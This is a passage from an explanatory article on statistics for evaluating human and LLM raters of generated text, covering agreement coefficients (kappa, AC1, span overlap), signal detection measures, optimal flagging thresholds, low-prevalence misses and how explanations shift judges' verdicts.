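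Statisticians disagree about when to use AC1. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes a simulation study that recommends it for small, lopsided samples because it varies less from sample to sample. The paper also cites Vach and Gerke, who argued in 2023 that replacing κ with AC1 changes the question. Their objection is strong when the purpose is to find errors. If two raters accept all 100 answers without reading them, AC1 is 1. Cohen's κ is undefined in that case because its formula divides zero by zero, so the researcher can at least tell that the verdicts contain no evidence about whether the raters can recognise a false answer.

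### Agreeing on what is wrong

A simpler remedy is to calculate agreement for each label separately. If $n_{kk}$ is the number of items that both raters give label $k$, and $n_{Ak}$ and $n_{Bk}$ are the numbers that each rater gives that label,

$$\text{agreement on } k = \frac{2\,n_{kk}}{n_{Ak} + n_{Bk}}$$

In the lopsided set, this gives 176/186, or 0.95, for "correct" and 4/14, or 0.29, for "false". When one rater marks an answer "false", the other does so only 29% of the time.

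| Measure | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's κ | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Fleiss' κ | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's α | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on "correct" | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on "false" | 0.90 | 0.29 |

The low κ for the lopsided set signals a problem, and the per-label figures show that raters agree on which answers are correct but hardly at all on which are incorrect. AC1 mostly reflects their agreement on correct answers.

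Ahmed and colleagues' study contains a more extreme case. Doctors wrote 2,000 reference answers for comparison with the models' answers. Two other doctors checked each reference answer, accepting it if it was medically correct and sufficiently complete. Both accepted 1,804 answers, both rejected 4, and they split on 192. Percent agreement was 90.4%, κ was −0.011 and AC1 was 0.894.

The first and second verdicts on the 2,000 answers each included 100 rejections, but only four answers were rejected both times. Agreement was therefore 0.95 on "accept" and 0.04 on "reject". Two sets of 100 answers picked at random would have five in common on average. AC1 can be high even when rejections overlap no more than they would by chance.

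Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that κ gives no evidence of agreement beyond chance, and they cautiously kept only the answers that both doctors had accepted. However, if one doctor's rejections are really unrelated to another's, a third doctor would probably reject about 5% of the 1,804 remaining answers. One likely reason for the low agreement is that the instructions let doctors reject an answer for being wrong, irrelevant or incomplete, and people can reasonably differ about how much a short medical answer should include.

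A negative κ also appears in ratings of generated text. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026), five experts reviewed answers about the European Union before an Icelandic public service launched. Reviewers of the same answer agreed 74% of the time on the criterion "no hallucinations", yet Fleiss' κ was below zero.

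For κ to be negative at 74% agreement, at least 85% of the verdicts must have been "no hallucinations". If each of the 82 answers with more than one review had exactly two reviewers, both could have reported a hallucination in at most about two answers, and they disagreed on about 21. Einarsson and colleagues relied on AC1 instead and described their agreement analysis as exploratory because so few answers had a second reviewer. The small number is a good reason for caution about κ, but the 21 or so disagreements matter just as much with a higher coefficient to anyone who wants to know how often the service gets something wrong.

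### An audit of automatic labels

Agreement between raters matters most when their verdicts are used to judge an automatic checker. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) audits VeriScore, a checker that works like FActScore but compares each claim with ten web search results. Two of the paper's authors independently labelled 300 claims sampled from answers by six versions of a Llama model, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts.

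The raters saw the question, the claim, the sentences around it, and the search results. They used only that evidence, so they judged whether it supported the claim, not whether the claim was true. A claim was supported if the evidence stated or clearly implied every part of it, including names and dates. Raters could choose "cannot tell", which the researchers counted as unsupported because VeriScore does the same. The raters also labelled whether the claim was relevant to the question and, for biographies, whether the person's Wikipedia article supported it.

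| Question | Claims compared | Percent agreement | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the web results support the claim? | 261 | 77.8% | 0.50 |
| Is the claim relevant to the question? | 266 | 84.2% | 0.54 |
| Does the Wikipedia article support the claim? | 173 | 82.1% | 0.64 |

The raters agreed more often about relevance than about support in Wikipedia, but κ was lower for relevance. The relevance labels must have been more lopsided, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

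On the 203 claims where both raters gave the same verdict about web support, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. The match was much better for one of its labels. The raters confirmed 97% of the claims it had labelled "supported" but only 65% of those it had labelled "unsupported". The published percentages fit these approximate counts:

| | Both raters: supported | Both raters: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
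| **VeriScore: supported** | 118 | 4 |
| **VeriScore: unsupported** | 28 | 53 |

The 97% and 65% are calculated across the rows and show how far to trust each VeriScore label. The columns give VeriScore's confirmation rate, about 81%, and its detection rate, about 93%. VeriScore missed few unsupported claims but wrongly flagged many supported ones, so Amatya and colleagues conclude that its scores probably understate how many claims have support. The sample was designed to have roughly equal numbers of claims with each VeriScore label, so the column rates would be different in ordinary answers.

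These results also leave out the 58 claims on which the raters disagreed, which are likely to be the hardest. VeriScore matched one rater's verdicts 79.7% of the time and the other's 75.1%, about as often as the raters matched each other. Based on the counts, the raters' agreement was about 0.83 on "supported" and 0.66 on "unsupported", a far smaller gap than in the medical study.

Agreement in the audit may have been a little higher because both raters were authors who knew the project well, and because one of them revised some labels after a check found labels that were missing or conflicted with the written rules. Raters who know only the instructions would probably agree less often.

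### Agreement on marked words

Cohen's κ requires a fixed list of items, which raters don't have when they mark errors in running text. One rater may mark two words and another a whole sentence. If researchers treated every word as an item, percent agreement would be high for almost any two raters, because most words are unmarked.

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, measured how much the marks overlap instead. If $A$ is one rater's set of marks and $\hat{A}$ the other's, and $a$ and $\hat{a}$ are overlapping marks from the two sets,

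$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{|a \cap \hat{a}|}{|a|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{|\hat{A}|}\sum_{\hat{a} \in \hat{A}}\frac{|a \cap \hat{a}|}{|\hat{a}|}$$

The vertical bars inside the sums denote the number of characters. Precision is the average share of the first rater's marks that the second rater also marked, and recall is the same measure with the raters swapped. The F1 score combines them as $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$.

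Suppose two raters read that the Golden Gate Bridge held the span record "until 1981". One marks "1981" (four characters) as an error, and the other marks "until 1981" (ten characters, counting the space). The overlap covers all of the first mark and 40% of the second, so F1 is 0.57 even though both raters found the same error. If they also chose different categories for it, such as "contradictory" and "misleading", the "hard" F1 would be 0, while the "soft" F1, which ignores categories, would still be 0.57.

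A measure called γ deals with other weaknesses. It pairs the raters' marks to get the best overall fit, penalises differences in position and category, and corrects for chance. Two marks that are close together but don't touch can therefore count as partial agreement. The maximum is 1, and there is no lower limit.

Neither measure works well when a rater marks no errors. F1 gives no credit when both raters rightly leave a text unmarked, and γ is undefined if either rater marks nothing. For these cases, Kasner and colleagues added a score of $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of errors the other rater marked. The score is 1 if neither rater marks anything and 0.25 if one marks three errors and the other none.

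Raters usually agree much less when marking errors than when giving yes/no verdicts. Seven of the paper's authors, who had written the guidelines, marked errors in the same 12 generated texts, such as weather forecasts and phone descriptions. Their agreement with each other averaged an F1 of 0.44 and a γ of 0.40. The crowd workers they hired had to score above 0.5 against the authors' marks on a qualifying test. That threshold was higher than the authors' own average, but the test used only a selection of the 12 texts.

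Overlap can be low because raters mark different boundaries for the same error, so Kasner and colleagues also checked whether the marks were correct. Of 108 marks by crowd workers, they judged 49 correct, 4 partly correct, 17 in the wrong category and 31 incorrect, and they could not decide on the other 7. Different boundaries therefore explain only part of the disagreement, since the incorrect marks were on text that had no such error. Language models did about as well, with 49.5% of their marks correct. Those correct marks had a hard overlap of only 24% with the human ones, which suggests that people had missed many real errors. Thomson and colleagues' basketball raters, who could look up most answers on one website, agreed with each other more closely.

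### Why high agreement does not prove accuracy

Suppose two raters check 100 claims, 20 of which are false. Ten of the false claims contain obvious errors, and the other ten repeat a misconception that both raters share. Both raters flag the ten obvious errors and accept the other 90 claims, so percent agreement is 100% and κ is 1, even though they flagged only half of the false claims.

A calculation based only on raters' verdicts cannot reveal whether they all made the same mistake. If everyone accepts a claim, the verdicts are the same whether the claim is true or false, so telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the verdicts. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* makes this argument about language models, and it applies equally to people.

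More elaborate statistics have the same problem. The Dawid–Skene model, a standard method, estimates each rater's accuracy from how the raters agree and disagree. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* applies it to the four systems' verdicts on company filings. The model estimated that each system correctly identified 98–99% of the filings without a debt limit. If all four systems found no limit in a filing, the model put the probability that it contained one below 0.0001. That estimate assumes that the systems err independently, which the verdicts cannot confirm.

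Human raters who share an outdated belief or rely on the same incomplete search results tend to make the same mistakes. Adding raters from the same group makes the agreement figure more precise but doesn't make these shared errors less likely. Researchers can learn more by choosing raters with different backgrounds or by including hidden test items with known answers.

Disagreement does set a limit on accuracy. When two raters give opposite yes/no verdicts on a claim with a definite answer, one of them must be wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their rate of disagreement:

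$$\text{average error rate} \ge \frac{1 - p_o}{2}$$

The raters in the audit disagreed on 22.2% of the claims. If every claim had one right label, they were wrong at least 11% of the time on average, whether or not their mistakes were independent. Their error rate could be much higher, because they could also have made the same mistake on claims they agreed about.

### When low agreement comes from the question

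Two raters can disagree without either making a mistake if they are answering different questions. Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, of which 60 are true and appear in the source, 30 are true but missing from it, and 10 are false and also missing. Rater A judges whether each claim is true and accepts 90, while Rater B judges whether the source supports it and accepts 60. They agree on 70% of the claims, with a Cohen's κ of 0.29.

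The pattern of disagreement can help identify the cause. In all 30 disagreements here, A accepts a claim that B rejects. That usually means the raters are using different rules or one is stricter than the other. Disagreements that run equally in both directions, as in the lopsided set, are more likely to come from oversights or hard items. Researchers can see this difference only in the full table of verdicts.

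Vague criteria can also lower agreement. In Einarsson and colleagues' study, AC1 was 0.83 for whether an answer had an appropriate scope but only 0.29 for whether it was good enough to publish. The second question requires experts to weigh several qualities, and two careful editors can have different standards for publication.

Instructions for raters are sometimes very unclear. Schmidtová and colleagues quote a scale on which 0 meant "no stuff that is not factual", while 1 was for text with even one incorrect item and also for gibberish. A rater might not know how to score an unsupported claim or a harmless opinion. Schmidtová and colleagues point out that low agreement doesn't necessarily mean careless work, especially if the researchers piloted the task and checked that raters understood it. Similarly, Mei and colleagues note that a single agreement coefficient can reflect both real differences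 of judgement and badly written instructions.

Researchers can test whether unclear instructions are lowering agreement by discussing a sample of disagreements, rewriting the instructions, and having the raters label new items. If agreement improves, the instructions were probably part of the problem. If it doesn't, the items may be hard or the raters may lack the knowledge they need, in which case further rewriting won't help.

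### What published studies report

Readers often can't make any of these checks because the figures are missing. Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination and found no agreement figure for 27 of them. Of the other 37, they classed agreement as high in 20, medium in 15 and low in 2.

Serious disagreement between raters about hallucinations is probably not rare. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that researchers who find low agreement don't report it, partly because they expect reviewers to hold it against them. If so, the published figures overstate agreement across the field. The high, medium and low classes are also rough, since they follow common thresholds for coefficients. The balanced and lopsided sets would fall into different classes even though their percent agreement is the same.

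Only 22 of the 64 evaluations described any step to ensure quality, such as a pilot or rater training, and only six gave raters' instructions with examples. Because each paper took so long to read, the survey's own authors divided the papers among themselves and did not measure their agreement, although two of them later checked all the entries.

Mei and colleagues' June 2026 survey covers human evaluation of longer generated text in general. They checked 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 for 20 details needed to repeat each study. Agreement figures appeared in 46% of the papers, and in 51% of those that reported having more than one rater. Half of the papers reported seven details or fewer, and none reported all 20. Mei and colleagues counted even a brief mention of a detail as reporting it, so the real gaps are probably larger.

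About 30% of the papers explained how the researchers had settled disagreements. Of these, 38% used a majority vote, 24% took an average and 17% had the raters reach a consensus. Readers need to know the method because it affects the reference labels. A majority vote gives a two-to-one split the same label as a unanimous verdict, and a middling average can come from two opposite scores.

The two surveys' rates aren't directly comparable because the surveys cover different topics and years and define their samples differently. Neither survey fully follows its own advice, either. For example, in describing their method, Mei and colleagues report 81% agreement between their raters on yes/no questions, with a κ of 0.51. The model paragraph they later offer other researchers describes the same work but gives 73% and 0.54.

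Missing details make studies hard to repeat. In the ReproHum project, several laboratories rerun published human evaluations of language technology. Belz, Thomson and colleagues described how the project chose its studies in a 2023 paper, *Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws*. Only 13% of the papers they considered were practical to repeat and had enough information available, even with the original authors' help. They then found flaws in all but one of the experiments they had selected. Repeating a flawed experiment exactly would have revealed little about human judgement, so they decided instead to standardise each experiment and then have it run twice.

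## Confirming correct content and catching false content as two tasks

Plain accuracy combines confirmation and detection in one score, so it can rank a careless rater above a careful one. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 90 are correct and 10 are false. One rater accepts them all without reading. Another reads carefully and judges 80% of the correct answers and 80% of the false ones correctly. Plain accuracy is 90% for the first rater and 80% for the second.

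| | Accepts everything | Reads carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 90 | 72 |
| Correct answers flagged | 0 | 18 |
| False answers flagged | 0 | 8 |
| False answers accepted | 10 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Average of confirmation and detection rates | 50% | 80% |

The rater who catches nothing has higher accuracy than the careful rater. The careful rater flags 26 answers, but only 8 of them are false, so an editor who follows up every flag will do 18 unnecessary checks. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, ranks these raters more sensibly. But it gives the same score to a rater who confirms 95% of true answers and detects 65% of false ones as to a rater who confirms 65% and detects 95%.

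### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory separates a rater's skill at detecting false content from their readiness to flag items as false. The theory assumes that each item causes the rater some doubt. False items usually cause more doubt than correct ones, but some correct items cause more doubt than some false ones. The rater flags any item that causes doubt above a certain threshold.

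If $H$ is the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the standard formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ takes a rate and gives the point on the normal (bell-shaped) curve with that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.84) \approx 1$ and $z(0.16) \approx -1$.

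Discrimination, $d'$, is the difference between the average doubt caused by false items and by correct ones, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for a rater who flags both kinds equally often. The threshold, $c$, is how much doubt a rater needs before flagging an item, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. It is positive for raters who are reluctant to flag and negative for those who flag readily.

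For the careful rater, $z(0.8)$ is 0.84 and $z(0.2)$ is −0.84, which gives a $d'$ of 1.68 and a $c$ of 0. In the next table, $d'$ stays at 1.68 and only the threshold changes.

| Threshold $c$ | Detection rate | Confirmation rate | False answers caught, of 10 | Correct answers flagged, of 90 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 44% | 97% | 4.4 | 3 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 91% | 6.3 | 8 | 88% |
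| 0 | 80% | 80% | 8.0 | 18 | 80% |
| −0.5 | 91% | 63% | 9.1 | 33 | 66% |
| −1.0 | 97% | 44% | 9.7 | 51 | 49% |

As the threshold falls, the rater catches more errors but also rejects more correct answers. An instruction such as "if in doubt, mark it false" lowers the threshold without making raters more skilled. To catch more errors and also accept more correct answers, the rater needs a higher $d'$, which takes better evidence, more skill or more time. With a $d'$ of 2.5 and a neutral threshold, for example, the rater would catch 89% of errors and accept 89% of correct answers.

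*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a failed attempt to make LLM judges better at finding omissions in AI-written clinical notes. The researchers changed what the judges checked, how they answered, how many votes they got and how the prompt was worded, and also used software to optimise the prompt. Every change moved the judges along the same weak trade-off, and none made their detection good enough to use. Rewritten instructions for people could fail in the same way, so researchers who test new instructions should report both rates.

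### How people and models use their thresholds

Discrimination and threshold vary separately in people too. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined experiments in which 194,438 people rated the accuracy of true and false news. On average, they rated true news 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false news. Politics mainly moved the threshold. People were more sceptical of news that went against their politics, by 0.78 standard deviations, but their ability to tell true from false did not change detectably.

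Across all the experiments, people were slightly better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. Experts in *EduPanel* (2026) were better at accepting correct content than at rejecting false content. They reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings (a $d'$ of about 1.1 and a $c$ of about 0.7). They caught 29% of errors that changed a rating by two points and 55% of those that changed it by four. The two results may differ because people expect many viral headlines to be false but expect an AI judge to be mostly right.

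An extreme threshold can lower a rater's accuracy even when the rater discriminates well. *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 66 photographs of real people and 132 generated portraits. In the main run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detected every generated portrait but also flagged 15 of the photographs. Its $d'$ was 3.41, compared with about 2.4 for adults in their twenties, but its threshold was −0.97, so its balanced accuracy was 88.6%, almost the same as theirs. With a neutral threshold, the same $d'$ would have given about 96%. The model averaged 91.9% when the researchers varied the practice examples, so the reduction in accuracy depended partly on which examples it saw.

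Some papers use the terms the other way round. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* treats true information as the signal, so a "false alarm" there means accepting something false. Readers need to check whether each study treats true or false information as the signal before comparing rates or thresholds.

### Where the threshold should lie

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is false, given everything the rater has seen. Accepting it has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$, where $C_M$ is the cost of a miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$, where $C_{FA}$ is the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

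$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + C_M}$$

Suppose a false claim that reaches readers takes 90 minutes to correct, while a false alarm takes up 10 minutes of an editor's time. The rater should then flag any claim with more than a 10% chance of being false, even though most flags near that threshold will be false alarms.

To turn this into a threshold, let $\pi$ be the prevalence, or the share of claims that are false. The evidence in front of the rater is some number of times likelier to come from a false claim than from a correct one. Flagging pays when that number exceeds

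$$\beta = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{C_{FA}}{C_M}, \qquad \text{which corresponds to} \quad c = \frac{\ln \beta}{d'}$$

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version for testing how well people check AI-assisted work. It adds the value of each correct verdict to the loss from the corresponding mistake.

In the example, 10% of the claims are false, so $\beta$ is 9 × 10/90, or 1, and the best threshold is 0. At that threshold, a rater with a $d'$ of 1.68 would cause 360 minutes of extra work per 100 claims. Accepting every claim would cause 900 minutes of extra work, as would flagging every claim.

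A rater who tries to maximise plain accuracy treats the two mistakes as equally bad. $\beta$ is then 9 and the best threshold is 1.3. The rater would judge about 92% of claims correctly but catch only about three of the ten false ones, and the extra work would rise to about 625 minutes. When errors are rare and misses are serious, an employer who pays raters by accuracy therefore rewards them for letting errors through. Peh and colleagues point out that paying only for errors caught rewards suspicion instead, and they recommend placing true but surprising statements among the false ones and scoring both.

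The rule assumes that the rater has already looked at the evidence. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, asks how long someone should spend looking. In this model, a draft contains an error with probability $q$, and the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the average time needed to find it. If an error costs $R$ minutes to fix when caught and $C$ minutes when missed, the best checking time is

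$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{C - R}$$

When the error rate is below $q^\dagger$, checking takes more time than it saves. That limit is about 0.85% if finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and missing it wastes 600. A checker should spend about 12 minutes on a draft if 10% of drafts contain an error, but less than one minute if 1% do. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. A better model therefore saves the checker time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the model's error rate falls below the limit.

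The calculation depends on knowing the error rate. Lijo tested what happens when a checker underestimates it, using an AI reviewer instead of people to check figures in short briefs against company filings. When told that the drafter made errors one-tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The calculation leaves out false alarms, so it probably understates the harm of long checks by nervous raters.

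### What happens when errors are rare

People tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in classic picture-search research that people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

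In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out which part of performance changes when targets are rare. Each comparison had one condition with targets in 1–30% of the pictures and another with targets in 40–60%. People's thresholds were 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare. Discrimination differed by 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Small studies tended to report bigger threshold shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller, but the direction was consistent.

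A higher threshold can be a sensible response to rare errors. In the example where a miss wastes 90 minutes and a false alarm wastes 10, if a better model cuts the share of false claims from 10% to 1%, the best threshold rises from 0 to 1.4. At that threshold the rater detects only 28% of the false claims, but flagging more would waste too much time on correct ones. Raising the threshold is a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as when someone overlooks a tumour or a wrong dose.

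People may also stop searching sooner. Researchers describe a "quitting threshold", the time someone searches before deciding that nothing is there. After a run of correct citations, a rater checking a long report might open fewer of the cited pages. The rater would then miss errors because they never saw the evidence, so telling them to be more suspicious of what they have seen wouldn't prevent these misses.

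Experiments with news headlines show a pattern similar to the one found in picture searches, although checking text is a different task. Orchinik (2024), in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, randomly assigned people to a mostly true or a mostly false news feed. After many true headlines, people were more likely to accept a false one, and after many false headlines, they were more likely to reject a true one. They also made mistakes more quickly on the rarer kind of headline. A later paper, *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, reports the same result when the experiment was repeated with rewards. This suggests that a rater who has just confirmed fifty claims will judge the next one less critically.

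Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose more when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the shift reverses, and people start counting borderline cases as the rare kind. Raters of generated text often get no feedback on individual verdicts, so the effect on them could be weaker than in the picture experiments, or reversed. An experiment that varied the share of false claims in generated answers would be better evidence than extrapolating from pictures.

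Remedies for missed rare targets have had limited success. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slower responses and working in pairs, but only one raised detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That change added short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, and it also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold would. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had more success when they scattered known targets through the work and gave feedback after each one, as described in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. People missed fewer targets without lowering their thresholds, but mainly targets of the kind they had practised on. If this carries over to text, practice with invented references would do little to help raters notice wrong dates.

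Prevalence also changes what a flag means, even if the rater's two rates stay the same. The share of flagged items that are false is

$$\frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi) F}$$

If a rater confirms 80% of true items and catches 80% of false ones, 80% of the rater's flags are right when half of the items are false, 31% when one in ten is, and 4% when one in a hundred is. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* tested a system first on reports with many planted errors and then on 800 ordinary reports. Only 14.6% of the ordinary reports contained an error, and 56.5% of the system's flags on them were right. Studies that plant errors in half of their items therefore show how well raters can tell true items from false ones, but they overstate how far a flag can be trusted in everyday work.

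### What a "cannot tell" option does

Raters who can choose "cannot tell" don't have to guess, but researchers must then decide how to count those answers. Suppose a rater judges 10 false claims and 90 correct ones as follows.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct claims | 10 | 60 | 20 |

The same verdicts produce three different results:

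| How "cannot tell" counts | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 75% | 14% | 1.74 |
| As a flag | 80% | 33% | 1.27 |
| As acceptance | 60% | 11% | 1.47 |

Leaving out "Not sure" answers gives the highest $d'$ because it removes the claims the rater found hardest. Two raters could therefore differ in $d'$ only because one of them answered "Not sure" more often. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise an AI in conversation, handles this reasonably well by excluding these answers from the signal detection analysis and reporting them separately.

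In small studies, the way researchers count "mixture" answers can change the results a lot. Raters in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* tried to tell human writing from AI writing and could also call a text a mixture. Of the 30 human texts, they called 13 AI-written and 12 mixtures. The false-alarm rate was 72% when the mixture answers were excluded, but it would be 43% if they were counted as "human" and 83% if they were counted as "AI-written".

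How researchers should count "cannot tell" answers depends on what happens to those claims next. If an editor holds back every claim that a rater couldn't settle, "cannot tell" has the same effect as a flag, and researchers should count it as one. If the claims go to a second rater, the useful figures are how often the first rater confirmed correct claims and caught false ones among the claims they settled, and the share of correct and of false claims they passed on.

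Researchers can avoid some of this by asking raters how confident they are that an item is false. Each cut-off on the confidence scale gives a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and plotting these pairs produces a curve. The area under the curve is the chance that raters doubt a randomly chosen false item more than a randomly chosen correct one. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of language models, calculates $d'$ from this area as $\sqrt{2}\,z(\text{area})$, which doesn't depend on where the threshold lies. A $d'$ of 1.68 corresponds to an area of 0.88.

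### When the model misleads

The formulas assume that raters' doubt follows two normal curves of equal width, one for correct claims and one for false claims. False content often doesn't fit this, because some errors are obvious and others are undetectable without a source the rater lacks. Suppose half of the false claims contain obvious errors and the rest look exactly like correct ones. A rater who flags the obvious errors and 1% of the correct claims has a $d'$ of 2.33. If the rater is then told to be stricter and flags another 30% of the unflagged claims at random, the detection rate rises to 65% and the false-alarm rate to 31%. The measure of discrimination, $d'$, falls to 0.89, although the rater is no worse at recognising errors.

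Researchers can test the assumption by changing the threshold and checking whether $d'$ stays the same. *Represented but misread* did this with language models by swapping the order of the answer options and by telling them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI. The same design would work with people, as long as each group judged the same items.

Pooling raters can also distort $d'$. If two raters each have a $d'$ of 1.68, but one has a threshold of 1 and the other of −1, their combined rates are 70% detection and 30% false alarms, which give a $d'$ of only 1.06. Calculating each rater's $d'$ first and then averaging is safer, provided each has judged enough items.

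Small samples cause a different problem. If a rater detects every false item, or none, $z$ is infinite. The usual correction, which both Peh and colleagues and Kim and colleagues use, adds half an item to the count and one to the total. With 10 false and 90 correct answers, however, a rater who accepts everything without reading anything gets corrected rates of 0.5/11 and 0.5/91, and so a $d'$ of 0.85, which looks like moderate skill. This error comes from the unequal group sizes and disappears when they are equal. Studies with few false items should also report the raw counts.

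### Whether the model's reasons help raters

Signal detection theory can show whether a rater discriminates well but not whether the model's explanation helped. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, designed a measure for that purpose. A rater first judges an answer alone, and then a rater judges it with the model's justification. The two judgments may come from different raters. This sorts the answers into four groups:

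| | Right verdict from the answer alone | Wrong verdict from the answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | Does the rater with the justification accept it? | Does the rater with the justification accept it? |
| **Answer is false** | Does the rater with the justification flag it? | Does the rater with the justification flag it? |

The score, $v_{\text{bal}}$, is the average of the accuracy in the four groups once the rater has the justification:

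$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(v_{\text{correct, right}} + v_{\text{correct, wrong}} + v_{\text{false, right}} + v_{\text{false, wrong}})$$

Each group counts equally, so a rater who accepts everything scores 1, 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.5 out of a possible 1, however accurate the model is.

A high score doesn't prove that the justification led raters to the right verdicts. If a rater has an 80% chance of being right each time they judge an answer, and the judgments are independent, their second judgments will score about 0.8 in all four groups even if the justification is useless. Measuring the justification's effect would require a comparison group that judged each answer twice without seeing it.

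The human part of the study was small. Nineteen university students who had passed a test of maths and English judged 40 answers, half of which were false, to competition-style maths problems. Each student judged eight answers without justifications and eight others with them, and had no calculator or scratch paper. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four of the roughly 150 verdicts in each condition, which could easily be chance. This is good evidence against a large benefit for students who can already work out much of the problem, but weak evidence of harm. The published figures also combine correct and false answers, so we can't tell from them whether the justifications changed how well students distinguished the two or only how readily they accepted an answer.

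Zhu and colleagues' other results come from three LLM judges: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For the same 40 answers, the judges' accuracy rose from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the justification. Accuracy also reached 85.0% without the justification if the judges could reason first, which suggests that a justification helps mainly when the rater hasn't worked through the problem. With the settings used in the main experiments, the judges agreed moderately with the students (κ of about 0.5).

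According to these judges, more accurate models did not give justifications that were easier to check. The table shows four of the seven models on school-level word problems. The last two columns give the share of false answers that the judges flagged when they saw the justification.

| Model | Accuracy | $v_{\text{bal}}$ | Flagged, if missed from the answer alone | Flagged, if caught from the answer alone |
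|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 47% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 60% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 7% | 26% |
| Qwen3 | 97.8% | 0.653 | 16% | 36% |

The judges accepted between 89% and 99% of the correct answers in every group, so the difference comes almost entirely from false answers. When DeepSeek-V3 was wrong, judges who had rejected its answer without a justification usually accepted it once they saw one. One exception to the pattern is Llama 4 Maverick on the competition problems, where it was right 90.3% of the time and had the highest score of the seven models, 0.833.

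Persuasive writing is only one possible explanation. A strong model's few remaining errors are probably on the hardest questions, where any judge would struggle, and these three judges were small models. Each test also used just 200 questions, so DeepSeek-V3 gave only about eight false answers, split between two groups. One version of the Tulu model scored 0.839 in the comparison of training stages and 0.788 in the comparison of models, although its accuracy was identical in both, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

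Scoring correct and false answers separately also shows whether a change improves discrimination or only moves the threshold. When Zhu and colleagues rewrote Llama 3.1 8B's competition-maths justifications as numbered steps, the judges flagged 3 and 9 percentage points more of the false answers in the two groups, but accepted 3 and 4 points fewer of the correct ones. Most of the gain came from judges being more willing to flag any answer, correct or false. For general-knowledge questions, they had a stronger model check each claim and added notes beside the doubtful ones, which gave the judges evidence that the original justifications lacked. The judges then flagged 22 and 14 points more of the false answers, while their acceptance of correct answers changed by at most about 2 points in either group.

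## How evidence and explanations shown to raters change the two rates

People who check generated text often get help, such as a source document, search results, or a model's explanation of why the text is right. This help can improve their discrimination or only move their threshold, and several experiments report enough detail to estimate the two effects separately. In most of these experiments, passages and links helped people tell true from false, while explanations supporting a verdict mainly made them accept more answers, including false ones.

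### The whole article, three passages or an explanation

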